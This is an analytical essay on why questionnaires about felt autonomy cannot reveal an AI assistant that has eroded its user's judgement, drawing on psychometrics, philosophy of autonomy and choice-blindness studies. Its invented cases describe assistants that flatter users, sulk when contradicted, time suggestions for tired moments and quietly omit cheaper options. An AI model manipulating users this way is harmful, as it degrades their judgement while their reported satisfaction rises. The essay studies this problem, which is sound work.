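# Why self-reports of human agency cannot detect a manipulator who has eroded the user's judgement

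## Agency, judgement and the questionnaires that ask about them

A self-report of agency is a person's own statement about how far she runs her life. It can be a questionnaire score, an interview answer or a rating given after using a piece of software. Psychologists developed the main questionnaires to study well-being and the experience of control, and researchers who work on robots and AI assistance have borrowed some of them to measure how much control users feel they keep. A user whose judgement has been damaged by the system must use that same judgement to answer, and better wording may not fix this.

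Ruth is an invented user, and her numbers are invented too. For six months she has made most of her decisions about money with an AI assistant. She answered eight questions about autonomy on a scale from 1 to 7 before she started and again now, and her average rose from 5.1 to 6.3. Both times she also worked through fifty practice decisions on saving, borrowing and insurance without the assistant, and a financial adviser marked each choice as sound or unsound. She made 37 sound choices the first time (74%) and 26 the second (52%). She used to talk large decisions over with five people and now talks them over with one.

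Anyone who saw only the questionnaire would count the assistant a success. The other two figures make that hard to believe, but they don't prove the assistant is at fault. Ruth may simply be out of practice, as people who use calculators get worse at long division, and she may have stopped asking four of her friends for advice because their advice was bad.

### The terms

Agency here means a person's capacity to form goals and act on them through her own working judgement. Judgement means the abilities she uses to weigh evidence, advice and her own values when she decides. Ruth may still set goals, such as clearing the mortgage or retiring at sixty, and act on them promptly. But she has less agency than she had six months ago if she now weighs evidence, advice and her values badly, or not at all, before she acts.

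Felt autonomy is a person's sense that her choices are her own, whether or not they are. Ruth's 6.3 measures her felt autonomy, and she may have answered honestly. Her answers expressed a self-assessment, which is a belief she first had to form about her own agency.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or damaging a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. An assistant that shows Ruth a fund's yearly charge next to a cheaper fund's gives her a reason. If it saves its suggestions for late at night, when she agrees to things faster, it bypasses her judgement. If it tells her week after week that her friends don't understand money, it may damage her judgement. The definition doesn't require intent, so a system can manipulate without planning to, because its training happened to reward the behaviour.

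A person's judgement is eroded when they have lost much of their ability to question or correct a particular source of influence. Ruth, for example, could be unable to doubt her assistant and still spot a fraudulent email at once. Her fall from 74% to 52% is therefore only indirect evidence of erosion. It shows that she chooses worse on her own, but nobody has yet checked whether she would notice if the assistant gave her bad advice.

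### Why alignment researchers want a measure of agency

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want, and a common standard in the field is the user's intent. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system can meet this standard and still leave its users with less agency than before.

The standard treats the user's intention as a fixed target. But people form their intentions under influence from the world around them, and an assistant that someone consults every day is part of that world. Such a system has two ways to win more approval. It can serve the intention she has, or it can move her towards an intention that is easier to serve. Mitelut and colleagues expect powerful systems to find the second way, because simple goals and predictable people make the problem easier to solve. They write the standard as a rule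 for choosing an action $a$:

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E_{AI}\big(H_{eval}(a),\, I\big)$$

Here $I$ is the user's intent, $H_{eval}(a)$ is the value a human evaluator would give the action, and $E_{AI}$ is the system's expectation of that value. Agency has no separate term, so it counts only if the evaluator notices that an action reduces her agency and rates the action lower as a result. Mitelut and colleagues argue that people may be unaware of such losses, since feeling in control is different from being in control.

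Their remedy is a separate term for agency. They define it as the sum of the goals open to a person at time $t$,

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

where $f$ rates each goal $g_i$ by what it would add to her long-term well-being and by whether she could achieve it. They then weight any goal that loses value with a penalty factor, so that a large gain on one goal cannot so easily excuse the complete loss of another. This is not quite agency as defined above. Their sum is about the options in front of a person, whereas the definition used here is about the judgement with which she picks among them. The two can come apart: a lottery winner with eroded judgement has plenty of options.

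Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small simulation. A person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that are equally rewarding on average in the long run. The value she places on each action drifts at random, and she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an assistant that has access to her values, recommends the action it rates highest, and raises the value she places on that action by a two-hundredth of the size of the random drift. Over the run, she comes to choose a single action almost exclusively. When they fix the assistant's record of her values at the starting point, her choices still narrow, but less severely.

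This simulation is weak evidence about people. No human took part, and the result follows largely from the feedback rule, since a small push that keeps pointing the same way will have more effect than a larger one that changes direction at every step. The paper is also mainly about superhuman systems, which Ruth's assistant may not be. The simulation is still relevant to Ruth's case because the simulated person collected more reward after her options had narrowed than she did without the assistant, so a satisfaction score tied to that reward would have gone up.

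A developer worried about this kind of loss cannot detect it from user satisfaction and has to measure agency some other way. Mitelut and colleagues would increasingly have AI systems do this, but the assessor might then be the system under suspicion. It would be easier to ask users about their own agency.

### What the questionnaires and ratings measure

Judging by its name, the Sense of Agency Scale is the most promising questionnaire. To develop it, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017, *The Sense of Agency Scale*) wrote 36 statements, asked 236 people from a student pool in Haifa to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and kept 13 statements, partly based on those ratings. Some statements describe control, such as being fully in control of what one does, or deciding for oneself whether and when to act. Others describe a lack of control, such as being surprised by the outcomes of one's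 actions, or feeling like a remote-controlled robot while acting. The answers fell into two groups, a positive and a negative sense of agency, which correlate only moderately (about −0.4).

Tapal and colleagues wanted to measure a person's general belief that she is an agent, across situations and regardless of whether she gets what she wants, and their checks fit that purpose. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, the two scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 and 0.74. In a second sample of 408 adults, the scores were related to, but distinct from, belief in free will and confidence in one's own competence, and the negative score correlated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms at 0.35. The researchers called the results preliminary and warned that they had validated only the Hebrew version. Other teams have since added translations. The most recent, *A Turkish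 translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* (Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues, 2026), included 316 adults.

This does not make the scale a test for bad influence. Ruth moves her own hand when she signs the form for a pension fund her assistant picked, and she can truthfully deny that she feels like a robot. The item closest to her situation describes being an instrument in the hands of someone or something else, but she would agree with it only if she had noticed the assistant's influence.

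In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rate four imagined household robots on six items modelled on the scale, each scored on five points. Compared with a robot the user steered, one that acted on its own after she had programmed it scored about 0.9 points lower, and one that an outside operator steered scored about 2 points lower. Felt control therefore responds strongly to who is in control, at least when people know who that is, as these participants did from the description of each robot.

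Ruth's own score comes from a different family of questionnaires. Hers is described in the manual *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, by Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020). It has 24 items on autonomy, competence and relatedness, and eight of them concern autonomy. Four of those eight cover satisfaction, such as feeling free in what one undertakes and feeling that one's decisions reflect what one really wants. The other four cover frustration, such as feeling forced into things one would not choose, or experiencing the day as a string of obligations. Respondents answer from 1 to 5 about their life at present. The standard form is free for academic use, but companies need written permission for commercial use.

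The *Basic Psychological Needs at Work Scale* (Ryan, 2016), an adaptation that covers the past four weeks in a job, also uses a range of 1 to 7. Ruth's score is the average of her eight answers, with the four frustration answers reversed (a 2 becomes a 6). Her answers added up to 41 before the assistant and 50 after it, so her score rose from 5.1 to 6.3, or roughly one step per item.

In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) tested those eight items on 1,051 people, with an average age of 20, in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. The items worked similarly in all four countries. Satisfaction of the needs was associated with life satisfaction and vitality, and frustration with depressive symptoms. These are good reasons to trust the scale as a guide to how people are doing, but the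 study compared self-reports with other self-reports and did not measure the quality of anyone's decisions.

The theory behind the scale also deliberately separates autonomy from independence. Chen and colleagues define autonomy as the experience of willingness, so someone who depends on others because she values doing so counts as autonomous. They dropped two candidate items, about having a real say and about doing things one's own way, because the items fitted badly in the Chinese sample, where the phrases may have suggested independence. So if Ruth gladly hands her finances to the assistant, a high score is correct, because the scale measures felt autonomy.

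Exit questions are cruder. At the end of a session or a study, the user says whether she felt pressured, or whether the final choice was hers. Such questions are quick to write and usually have not been validated. The closest validated measure is the Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which Polito and colleagues built for research on hypnosis. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment, Agency* includes a general form of the scale, with ten items about the experience just finished. Some items concern involuntariness and others effortlessness, because under hypnosis an action that seems to happen by itself is a sign of altered agency. Buyers of an AI assistant would probably consider the same ease a benefit.

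A questionnaire given after an interaction can also miss changes that happened during it, as Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose mind is it anyway*. They screened 434 articles, found 27 on agency in technology that extends people's mental abilities, and report a lack of objective measures. They propose tracking brain activity during the task. But they hope to measure perceived agency this way, so even complete success would only give a faster reading of felt autonomy.

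The last measure is the thumbs-up rating. The user clicks to approve or disapprove of a single answer, often seconds after it appears, and the developer learns which answers please people. The click contains no statement about choice, pressure or control. It resembles the $H_{eval}$ of the formula above, in that harm to the user's agency lowers the rating only if she notices the harm and minds it.

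### Three separate questions

Does Ruth feel free? Is she free? Did the assistant change either of these?

The need-satisfaction items are a reasonable way to measure whether she feels free, but establishing whether she is free requires evidence about her judgement. The fifty practice decisions and her shrinking circle of advisers provide some of that evidence. Some philosophers would reject this distinction between feeling free and being free, because on certain theories of autonomy a person's settled endorsement of her choices does much to make them her own.

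To find out whether the assistant caused any change, we need a baseline (a measurement from before the person used it) and a comparison with similar people who did not use it. For Ruth, we have only the baseline. Suppose that similar people without an assistant gained 0.9 points of felt autonomy over the same six months, perhaps because falling interest rates made their mortgages easier to pay. Then the assistant accounts for about 0.3 of Ruth's 1.2-point gain. Suppose their scores on the practice decisions also fell from 74% to 70% because the second set was harder. Then 18 of the 22 percentage points Ruth lost are still to be explained.

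A developer could run this comparison with thousands of randomly assigned users and measure only their questionnaire scores. If scores rose more among the assistant's users, the developer would know that the assistant raises felt autonomy. But both a good adviser and a successful manipulator could produce that result.

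## Whether people can be wrong about their own autonomy

Ruth's questionnaire score of 6.3 can mislead only if she can sincerely report that her choices are her own when they aren't. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, largely because they disagree about what autonomy is.

Most theories of autonomy combine competency conditions with authenticity conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are really hers. People can clearly be wrong about their competency. Many bad drivers believe they drive well, and Ruth may honestly believe she is still good with money while her unaided choices have got worse. Agency, as defined above, is mostly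 a matter of competency, so the premise holds to that extent. The main dispute is about authenticity, which matters because a manipulator might leave Ruth's abilities alone and change what she wants.

### Four people who defer

Three more invented people will help to compare the theories. Like Ruth, they all hand decisions to someone or something else.

A monk vowed obedience to his abbot at thirty, after living in the monastery for three years and debating the decision with himself. The abbot now decides where he lives and what work he does. A heart patient has read about two drugs, knows that she can't weigh their risks, and asks a cardiologist with a good record to choose for her. Owen has spent two years using an assistant that praised him whenever he took its advice and became long-winded and sounded faintly disappointed whenever he argued. He now lets it make nearly every decision,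 enjoys doing so, and would be sorry to lose the habit.

All four would sincerely agree that their decisions reflect what they really want. Most people would probably believe the monk and the patient but hesitate to believe Owen.

### Endorsement, and who installed it

Harry Frankfurt published the best-known endorsement theory in 1971. It starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition as her desire that a particular desire be her will. She acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict therefore takes his drug against his will. A willing addict takes it freely, because he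 is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded.

Owen resembles the willing addict. He wants to defer and is glad that he wants to, so on this theory he defers freely. But Frankfurt holds that the willing addict, though he acts freely, lacks freedom of the will, because he would crave the drug even if he wanted not to. As the philosopher Scanlon explains, it is only a coincidence that the addict approves of the desire he acts on. Owen has never tried to stop deferring, and perhaps he couldn't. So even on Frankfurt's theory, he could be sincerely wrong about how free he is.

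Frankfurt also says that a person feels this lack of freedom when he notices that the desire he acts on is not the one he wants to act on, or realises that the two match by "only a happy chance". Owen has noticed neither, so he has no such feeling to report.

A more thorough assistant could satisfy the theory completely by leaving Owen able to stop deferring if he ever wanted to, while making sure that he never wanted to. Philosophers know this problem from a story by Alfred Mele, retold in *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018). Beth has worked for years to become kind, and Chuck has worked equally hard to become wholehearted about his cruelty. While Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and installs Chuck's, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly,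 and she kills him without reservation. Beth meets Frankfurt's conditions, but many people find it hard to believe that she acted freely.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence, allowing that another agency might be responsible for a person's having free will. Gerald Dworkin's own endorsement theory adds a requirement of independence, which is that other people must not have manipulated the person's deliberation. This gives the expected verdict on Beth, but only because it makes the verdict depend on where her endorsement came from, which she can't find out by checking whether she endorses her desire.

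Asking whether Beth endorses her endorsement doesn't help either. If a manipulator can shape what someone wants, he can also shape her reflections on it, and testing each level by the next one up leads to an infinite regress. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order volitions have no special claim to be the person's real self. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded the point. In later articles Frankfurt relied on wholehearted identification, but Beth has that too.

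Endorsing one's own desires can seem insufficient for autonomy even when nobody has tampered with one's brain. Thomas Hill's deferential wife, much discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer on some matters in exchange for his deference on others. Andrea Westlund points out that this woman is remarkably unambivalent, so she counts as autonomous on Frankfurt's theory. Susan Babbitt replies that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy can't apply to a self of that kind.

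Hill's description also suggests how the patient differs from Owen. The patient gives up one decision, for a reason that applies to that decision, and keeps her own views about everything else, while Owen has come to defer on nearly everything.

### How the value got there

In John Christman's theory, whether a desire is authentically a person's own depends on her history. In the earlier version, the desire is authentic if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. In the later version, she must not be alienated from the desire when she reflects critically on how she came to have it. She is alienated from it if she judges it negatively or has negative feelings about it.

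On Christman's theory, Owen's wish to defer is not authentic if he would be appalled by a record of his two years with the praise and the little sulks marked. This is true even before he sees the record, when he would sincerely vouch for the wish. Owen can therefore be wrong about his own autonomy, because whether the wish is authentic depends on how he would react to facts he hasn't seen.

But Owen may read the record and not object. Paul Benson raised this difficulty with the example of a talented student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't meet the fashion industry's norms of appearance. Benson argued that she has absorbed these norms so thoroughly that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched it happen. Christman can answer that the reflection must itself be free of distortion. That seems right, but it makes Owen's lack of objection hard to interpret. He may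 have considered the matter and be content, or the assistant may also have taught him not to mind.

Beth was surprised by the change in her values because it happened overnight and she remembered the old ones. Owen's values changed over two years, so there was no single day on which he would have noticed. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) make awareness a basic condition of authentic change, because a person can't judge whether a shift in her values fits who she is unless she could in principle become aware of it. They also argue that altered values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills. A skill may return once the person stops using the system, but someone trying to recover her old values has to overcome the new ones.

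Cyr defends Frankfurt by arguing that nobody chooses the character she starts life with, so if people are ever free, they must be able to act freely from a character they did not control. In that respect Beth is like everyone else. The argument does defeat the idea that autonomy requires freedom from all influence. Cavalli reports in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* that the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called this idea "a philosophical fantasy". But the argument is less convincing about Beth, because she had spent years building the values that were erased, while a newborn has none to erase. Even if Cyr is right that Beth acted freely that morning, her friends would still want to know what happened in the night, and a company whose product had done something similar to its customers would want to know too.

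On any historical theory, whether someone is autonomous depends partly on her past. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of authors hold a view of this kind. If two people's minds are now exactly alike, but one reached her values by thinking and the other was manipulated into hers, they would give the same sincere answers to every question about how free they are. If they both said they were autonomous, only the first would be right.

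### Self-trust and the ability to answer

Another group of philosophers looks at how a person relates to herself and to other people. Many of them call autonomy relational, because parents, teachers and friends help to produce it and bad relationships can stunt it. They judge dependence by its effect on the person rather than treating it as a failure in itself.

In early work, Benson argued that autonomy depends on normative competence, the ability to recognise the standards that apply to a choice and use them to assess one's options. This is close to judgement as defined above. Ruth has the relevant competence if she can still count a fund's charges against it when the assistant recommends the fund. If she no longer thinks of charges at all, she has lost some of that competence and is unlikely to notice.

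Benson later argued that autonomy also involves self-worth, in that a person must trust her own decision-making enough to take responsibility for it. The deferential wife lacks this trust, and Owen may too. But self-trust has the same weakness as endorsement when used as a safeguard against manipulation. An assistant that flatters Ruth about her financial instincts will make her trust herself more while her choices get worse.

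Westlund proposes a different condition. A woman can be freely and authentically committed to norms that subordinate her, provided that she is answerable to others for the commitment. The monk would meet this condition, since he can explain why he lets an abbot choose his work, listen to objections and reply to them. The patient can do the same in two sentences. Owen might say that the assistant knows best and, if pressed, ask the assistant what to reply. People can be wrong about their answerability, since someone who has never had to defend a choice may overestimate how well she could. Other people can also observe it, although a well-coached user might learn to recite good answers.

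Some theorists, including Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, also require substantive independence, which means that a person must form her desires and plans free from external constraint, especially by other people. Oshana treats autonomy as a lasting condition in which a person has actual power over the choices that direct her life. A contented slave lacks that power however he feels about it, and the monk seems to lack it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's authority can't count as autonomous, the concept covers only the ways of life that a particular outlook approves of. A test of AI systems based on this theory would also judge that monasteries undermine autonomy.

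### Preferences that shrink to fit

In Jon Elster's example of adaptive preference formation, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Elster distinguishes this from learning by its cause. A fox who tasted the grapes and found them sour would have learned something, but this fox dropped his desire because it was unpleasant to keep. Elster describes the process as operating "behind the back" of the person. If asked, the fox would sincerely deny that he is missing anything.

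The same process could improve Ruth's answers to the frustration items on her questionnaire. If she lost confidence in choosing funds and then decided that choosing them was never worth her time, she would feel forced into fewer things and report less frustration, even though she had no more control than before.

Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to habits that people form over a lifetime. She describes Vasanti, a woman in India whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also a part of a woman's lot that she had to put up with. Her report about the pain was accurate, but habit had narrowed her sense of what she could reasonably refuse.

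Serene Khader objects to treating adaptive preferences as proof that a person lacks autonomy. On her account, these preferences are a problem because they conflict with the person's basic flourishing, and a person can hold them with her autonomy and agency intact. A woman who stays with a violent husband may be making the best of terrible options. In that case, an observer who attributes her choice to a defective will misdescribes both her and her options. Marilyn Friedman likewise allows that a woman may stay because of religious norms that she has reflected on and deeply cares about. But Friedman concedes that reflection under coercive conditions is less likely than usual to show what someone really cares about.

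Khader's criticism limits how much the example of the fox shows. Adaptive preferences are a good reason not to read satisfaction as a sign that someone is doing well, but they don't show that every contented person in a bad situation is wrong about her autonomy.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies the theories to the four invented people. Each cell shows whether the person's deference counts as autonomous.

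| Theory | Ruth | The monk | The patient | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Yes, if she stands behind her choices | Yes | Yes | Yes, though he may lack freedom of the will |
| History (Christman, Mele) | Depends on how the assistant changed her | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Answerability (Westlund) | Depends on whether she can defend her choices | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
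| Substantive independence (Stoljar, Oshana) | Depends on how far the assistant steers her plans | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Minimal view (Narayan, described below) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If autonomy depends on how a person came to hold their values, Owen is probably not autonomous, but this is less certain than it would be for Beth. Her case in Mele's story is clear because the psychologists bypassed her judgement altogether. Nobody erased Owen's values in his sleep, and he could perhaps have objected at any point in the two years. An assistant that works through conversation gives its user at least some chance to resist, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about how much of a chance is enough.

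Whether Ruth's verdicts are correct depends mostly on facts she isn't well placed to report. She hasn't seen how the assistant's suggestions changed over six months or compared herself with the person she would be if she had never used it.

Ruth may also be right about her autonomy in general but wrong about her autonomy over money. Diana Meyers separates the capacity to decide in particular situations from the capacity to decide the major questions of a life, and a person can have one without the other. Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about fields of activity: relying on AI can reduce someone's autonomy in the field where she uses it but not in others. They don't think every such loss matters. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant may have made a good trade. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions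 and values. Ruth's eight items cover her life in general, so her average could be high and accurate overall even if she had lost autonomy over her finances.

### The case for taking people at their word

Many philosophers are uneasy with this line of thought, with good reason. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. These women say that seclusion limits their education and mobility and makes them depend on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. An outsider who told them they had mistaken oppression for choice would not be pointing out any cost they hadn't already considered. Narayan warns against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

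She proposes a minimal standard instead. A choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has coerced her outright. Sarah Buss defends a similar view, that people are autonomous by default and lose their autonomy only when an affliction such as intense pain, depression or obsession is severe enough to distort their reasoning.

The political motive for such views is strong. Autonomy protects a person from interference, whereas someone who lacks it, such as a small child, may properly be cared for and treated paternalistically. Telling Ruth that she is mistaken about running her own life therefore threatens her standing as well as correcting a belief. The person who tells her may also simply dislike her choices. Content-neutral theories, which place no limits on what an autonomous person may want, exist partly to stop people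 from counting someone as self-governing only when she chooses what they would choose. This neutrality protects the monk and anyone with unfashionable tastes.

The objection establishes that Ruth has the authority to decide, but not that she can't be mistaken about what has influenced her. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation because she has misunderstood her prognosis. The decision is hers and her doctors must respect it, but she is still mistaken about her prognosis. There is also psychological evidence that people often misjudge what has influenced them.

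Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, and any plausible account must grant it to most people. Ideal autonomy is the condition of someone fully authentic and free from manipulative influences, a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. Ruth can fall well short of the ideal without knowing it and still keep every right that goes with basic autonomy. The measurement problem assumes only that her report can be false. Whether anyone may ever act against that report is a separate practical dispute.

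### What it costs to define the mistake away

If autonomy is nothing more than felt autonomy, the measurement problem disappears, because a sincere and careful answer is always correct. Chen and colleagues come near this view when they define autonomy as the experience of willingness. That definition is sensible for research on well-being but works badly as a standard for AI systems. Suppose one assistant gives its users reasons and leaves them with an average score of 5.8, while another trains its users as Owen's did and leaves them at 6.6. On this view, the second assistant has done more for its users' autonomy, and its developer should train the next version to do the same thing more thoroughly.

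Frankfurt's theory removes less of the problem. Owen could still misreport what he endorses, or overestimate his ability to stop. But the theory does remove the hardest case, because it counts a person as acting freely even if a manipulator installed their endorsement, as long as that endorsement is complete and stable. Anyone who accepts this has to say that Beth and the deferential wife act freely too. Frankfurt was willing to say this about manipulated people in general, so the position is consistent.

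The minimal view removes the problem in another way. It counts nearly every adult who answers the questionnaire as autonomous whatever she writes, so her answers add little information. Narayan designed this standard to limit what governments may do to people, and it works well for that purpose. A developer who used it to compare two assistants would find that both left their users fully autonomous unless one had used threats or made its users ill.

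Someone who accepts these drawbacks and continues to call Owen autonomous still has to ask whether Owen could tell if the assistant began to give him bad advice. That question is about Owen's judgement, and its answer doesn't depend on which theory of autonomy is correct.

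## How a person arrives at a report of autonomy

Ruth takes a few seconds to circle a 6 for the item on her questionnaire about whether her decisions reflect what she really wants. But her answer depends on what she noticed over the past six months, how she explains her choices to herself, what she expects of someone who runs her own life, and what she is willing to put on a form.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
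|---|---|---|
| Noticing | What the assistant showed, said and left out | The influences she is aware of |
| Attribution | Those influences, and her ideas about what moves people | A belief about why she chose as she did |
| Comparison | That belief, and her standard for running her own life | A self-assessment |
| Answer | The self-assessment, and her sense of who is asking and why | A number on the form |

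Respondents don't work through these steps in order, and a tired one may circle the number that suits her mood. Separating the steps is still useful because errors at different steps need different remedies. A promise of anonymity may make Ruth franker, for instance, but it can't make her aware of an influence she never noticed.

### Noticing an influence

People can miss large changes to their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them a picture as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of these cases, he used a conjuror's double card to hand over the face they had rejected.

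The researchers excluded two people who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick. Of the remaining 354 swaps, participants noticed 46 (13%) at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone, explained the trick, and let people who now suspected something pick out the swapped cards. Even with generous counting, the detection rate was no more than 26%. People detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

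The researchers also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment and asked people whether they would notice it. Among those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would. So there is little point in asking Ruth whether she would notice if her assistant misled her.

The participants had little at stake and no reason to be on guard. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most of them would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. The participants' detection rates therefore describe people who trust the situation, as most users of a well-liked assistant probably do. A manipulative assistant could keep that trust by being accurate about the interest rates Ruth checks and careless about the fund charges she doesn't. It could also leave out options, such as a cheaper fund, since she is unlikely to notice they are missing.

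People are much more likely to notice a swap when someone first helps them remember how they made their choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students. They planned three swaps for each student but stopped as soon as the student openly noticed one. For one of the planned swaps, the interviewer handed the picture back face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how she knew that she had decided, but never why she had chosen the face, because that question invites people to justify themselves. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after such an interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one.

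The interviewer knew about the swaps and might have hinted at them, though Petitmengin and colleagues report that they checked the transcripts and found no suggestions about the faces. Only 8 of the 20 detections came as soon as the student turned the picture over, and the rest came during the questioning afterwards. The difference is still large, and it counts against the idea that people have no access to how they choose.

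A careful interviewer might therefore learn more from Ruth than a questionnaire would, particularly by asking how she made one specific decision. But the students had seen the original face only moments earlier, so they had a memory to recover. Ruth would be trying to recall six months of conversations, and she has no memory of the options her assistant left out.

### Attributing the choice to a cause

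Ruth may remember everything the assistant showed her and still be wrong about why she chose as she did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Their answers are right only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible.

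In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Newell and Shanks (2014) object to this study in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. The shoppers may have moved from left to right, switching to the next pair if it was as good as the last. That rule would lead them to the right-hand end without position itself influencing them. In that case, their denials were accurate and the interviewers had asked about the wrong cause. The objection weakens the study as evidence that people don't know their own minds. But it does little to defend the questionnaire,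 because Ruth could also truthfully say that nobody had pressured her if the assistant had worked by changing the order of her options.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments avoids the problem. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer ("Tide", in this case) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But the number who said so bore little relation to the number influenced. For one target word, more than twice as many students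 reported an effect as had been influenced, and for another, none reported one.

People also blame things that didn't affect them. When a power saw ran in the corridor during a film, 55% of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. A user's complaint about manipulation can therefore be mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson chose the situations they studied largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the results don't show how often people wrongly explain their choices in ordinary life.

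The face experiment shows how convincing a wrong explanation can be. Some of Johansson's participants praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest, so an interviewer listening only for hesitation could not have told the two apart.

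An assistant could corrupt this step by supplying the plausible cause itself. Suppose it puts an expensive fund at the top of a list and, after Ruth picks it, compliments her on her eye for long-term value. She now has a flattering, easily remembered reason for her choice, which she will probably give if asked. Some experiments on AI persuasion test whether people recognise such influence.

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical draft, raises the possibility that an assistant trained on someone's history could fit its suggestions to her habits so well that she experiences them as her own ideas. The draft's example is a woman whose trading software has learned from three years of her transactions. She approves its strategies and never overrides them, even after it begins to exploit less informed traders. The draft offers no experiment to show that this happens, but it could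 apply to Ruth, whose assistant has had six months to learn her habits.

### Comparing oneself with a standard

By now Ruth has some belief about how she makes her decisions. To turn it into a score, she needs a standard, which the questionnaire doesn't provide. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes the respondent as her own standard.

The standard a person rates herself by can change, which researchers call response shift. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then he has a kidney stone. His back hurts as much as before, but he now rates it at 3 because he can imagine something much worse. After a shift like this, equal scores at two times mean different things.

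In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change while studying organisations. Alpha change is a real change in the thing measured, as when Ruth gets worse at weighing a fund's charges. Beta change is a change in how the respondent uses the scale, as when Ruth gives a 6 to the amount of control she used to call a 5. *The measurement and control of beta change* describes gamma change as a change in the respondent's basic understanding of what is being measured. Ruth might once have taken "my decisions" to mean decisions she had worked out, and now take it to mean those she had approved.

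Sprangers and Schwartz later developed a theory of response shift for medicine. They kept the change of scale, which they called recalibration, and the change of meaning, which they called reconceptualisation. They added reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of a concept matters to the respondent. Ruth would be reprioritising if she came to care more about deciding quickly and less about understanding what she had decided.

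A small model shows how much a moving standard can hide. Let $A$ be the agency a person believes she has and $S$ the amount she would count as fully running her own life, both on an invented scale from 0 to 100. On a questionnaire from 1 to 7, she answers

$$\text{score} = 1 + 6 \times \frac{A}{S}$$

up to a maximum of 7. Before Owen had an assistant, his agency was 60 and his standard was 80, so he scored 5.5. Two years later his agency has fallen by half, to 30, and he knows roughly how little he decides. But his standard has also fallen by half, to 40, because he has come to think that hardly anyone makes these decisions alone. He scores 5.5 again. By his old standard, he would have scored 3.25.

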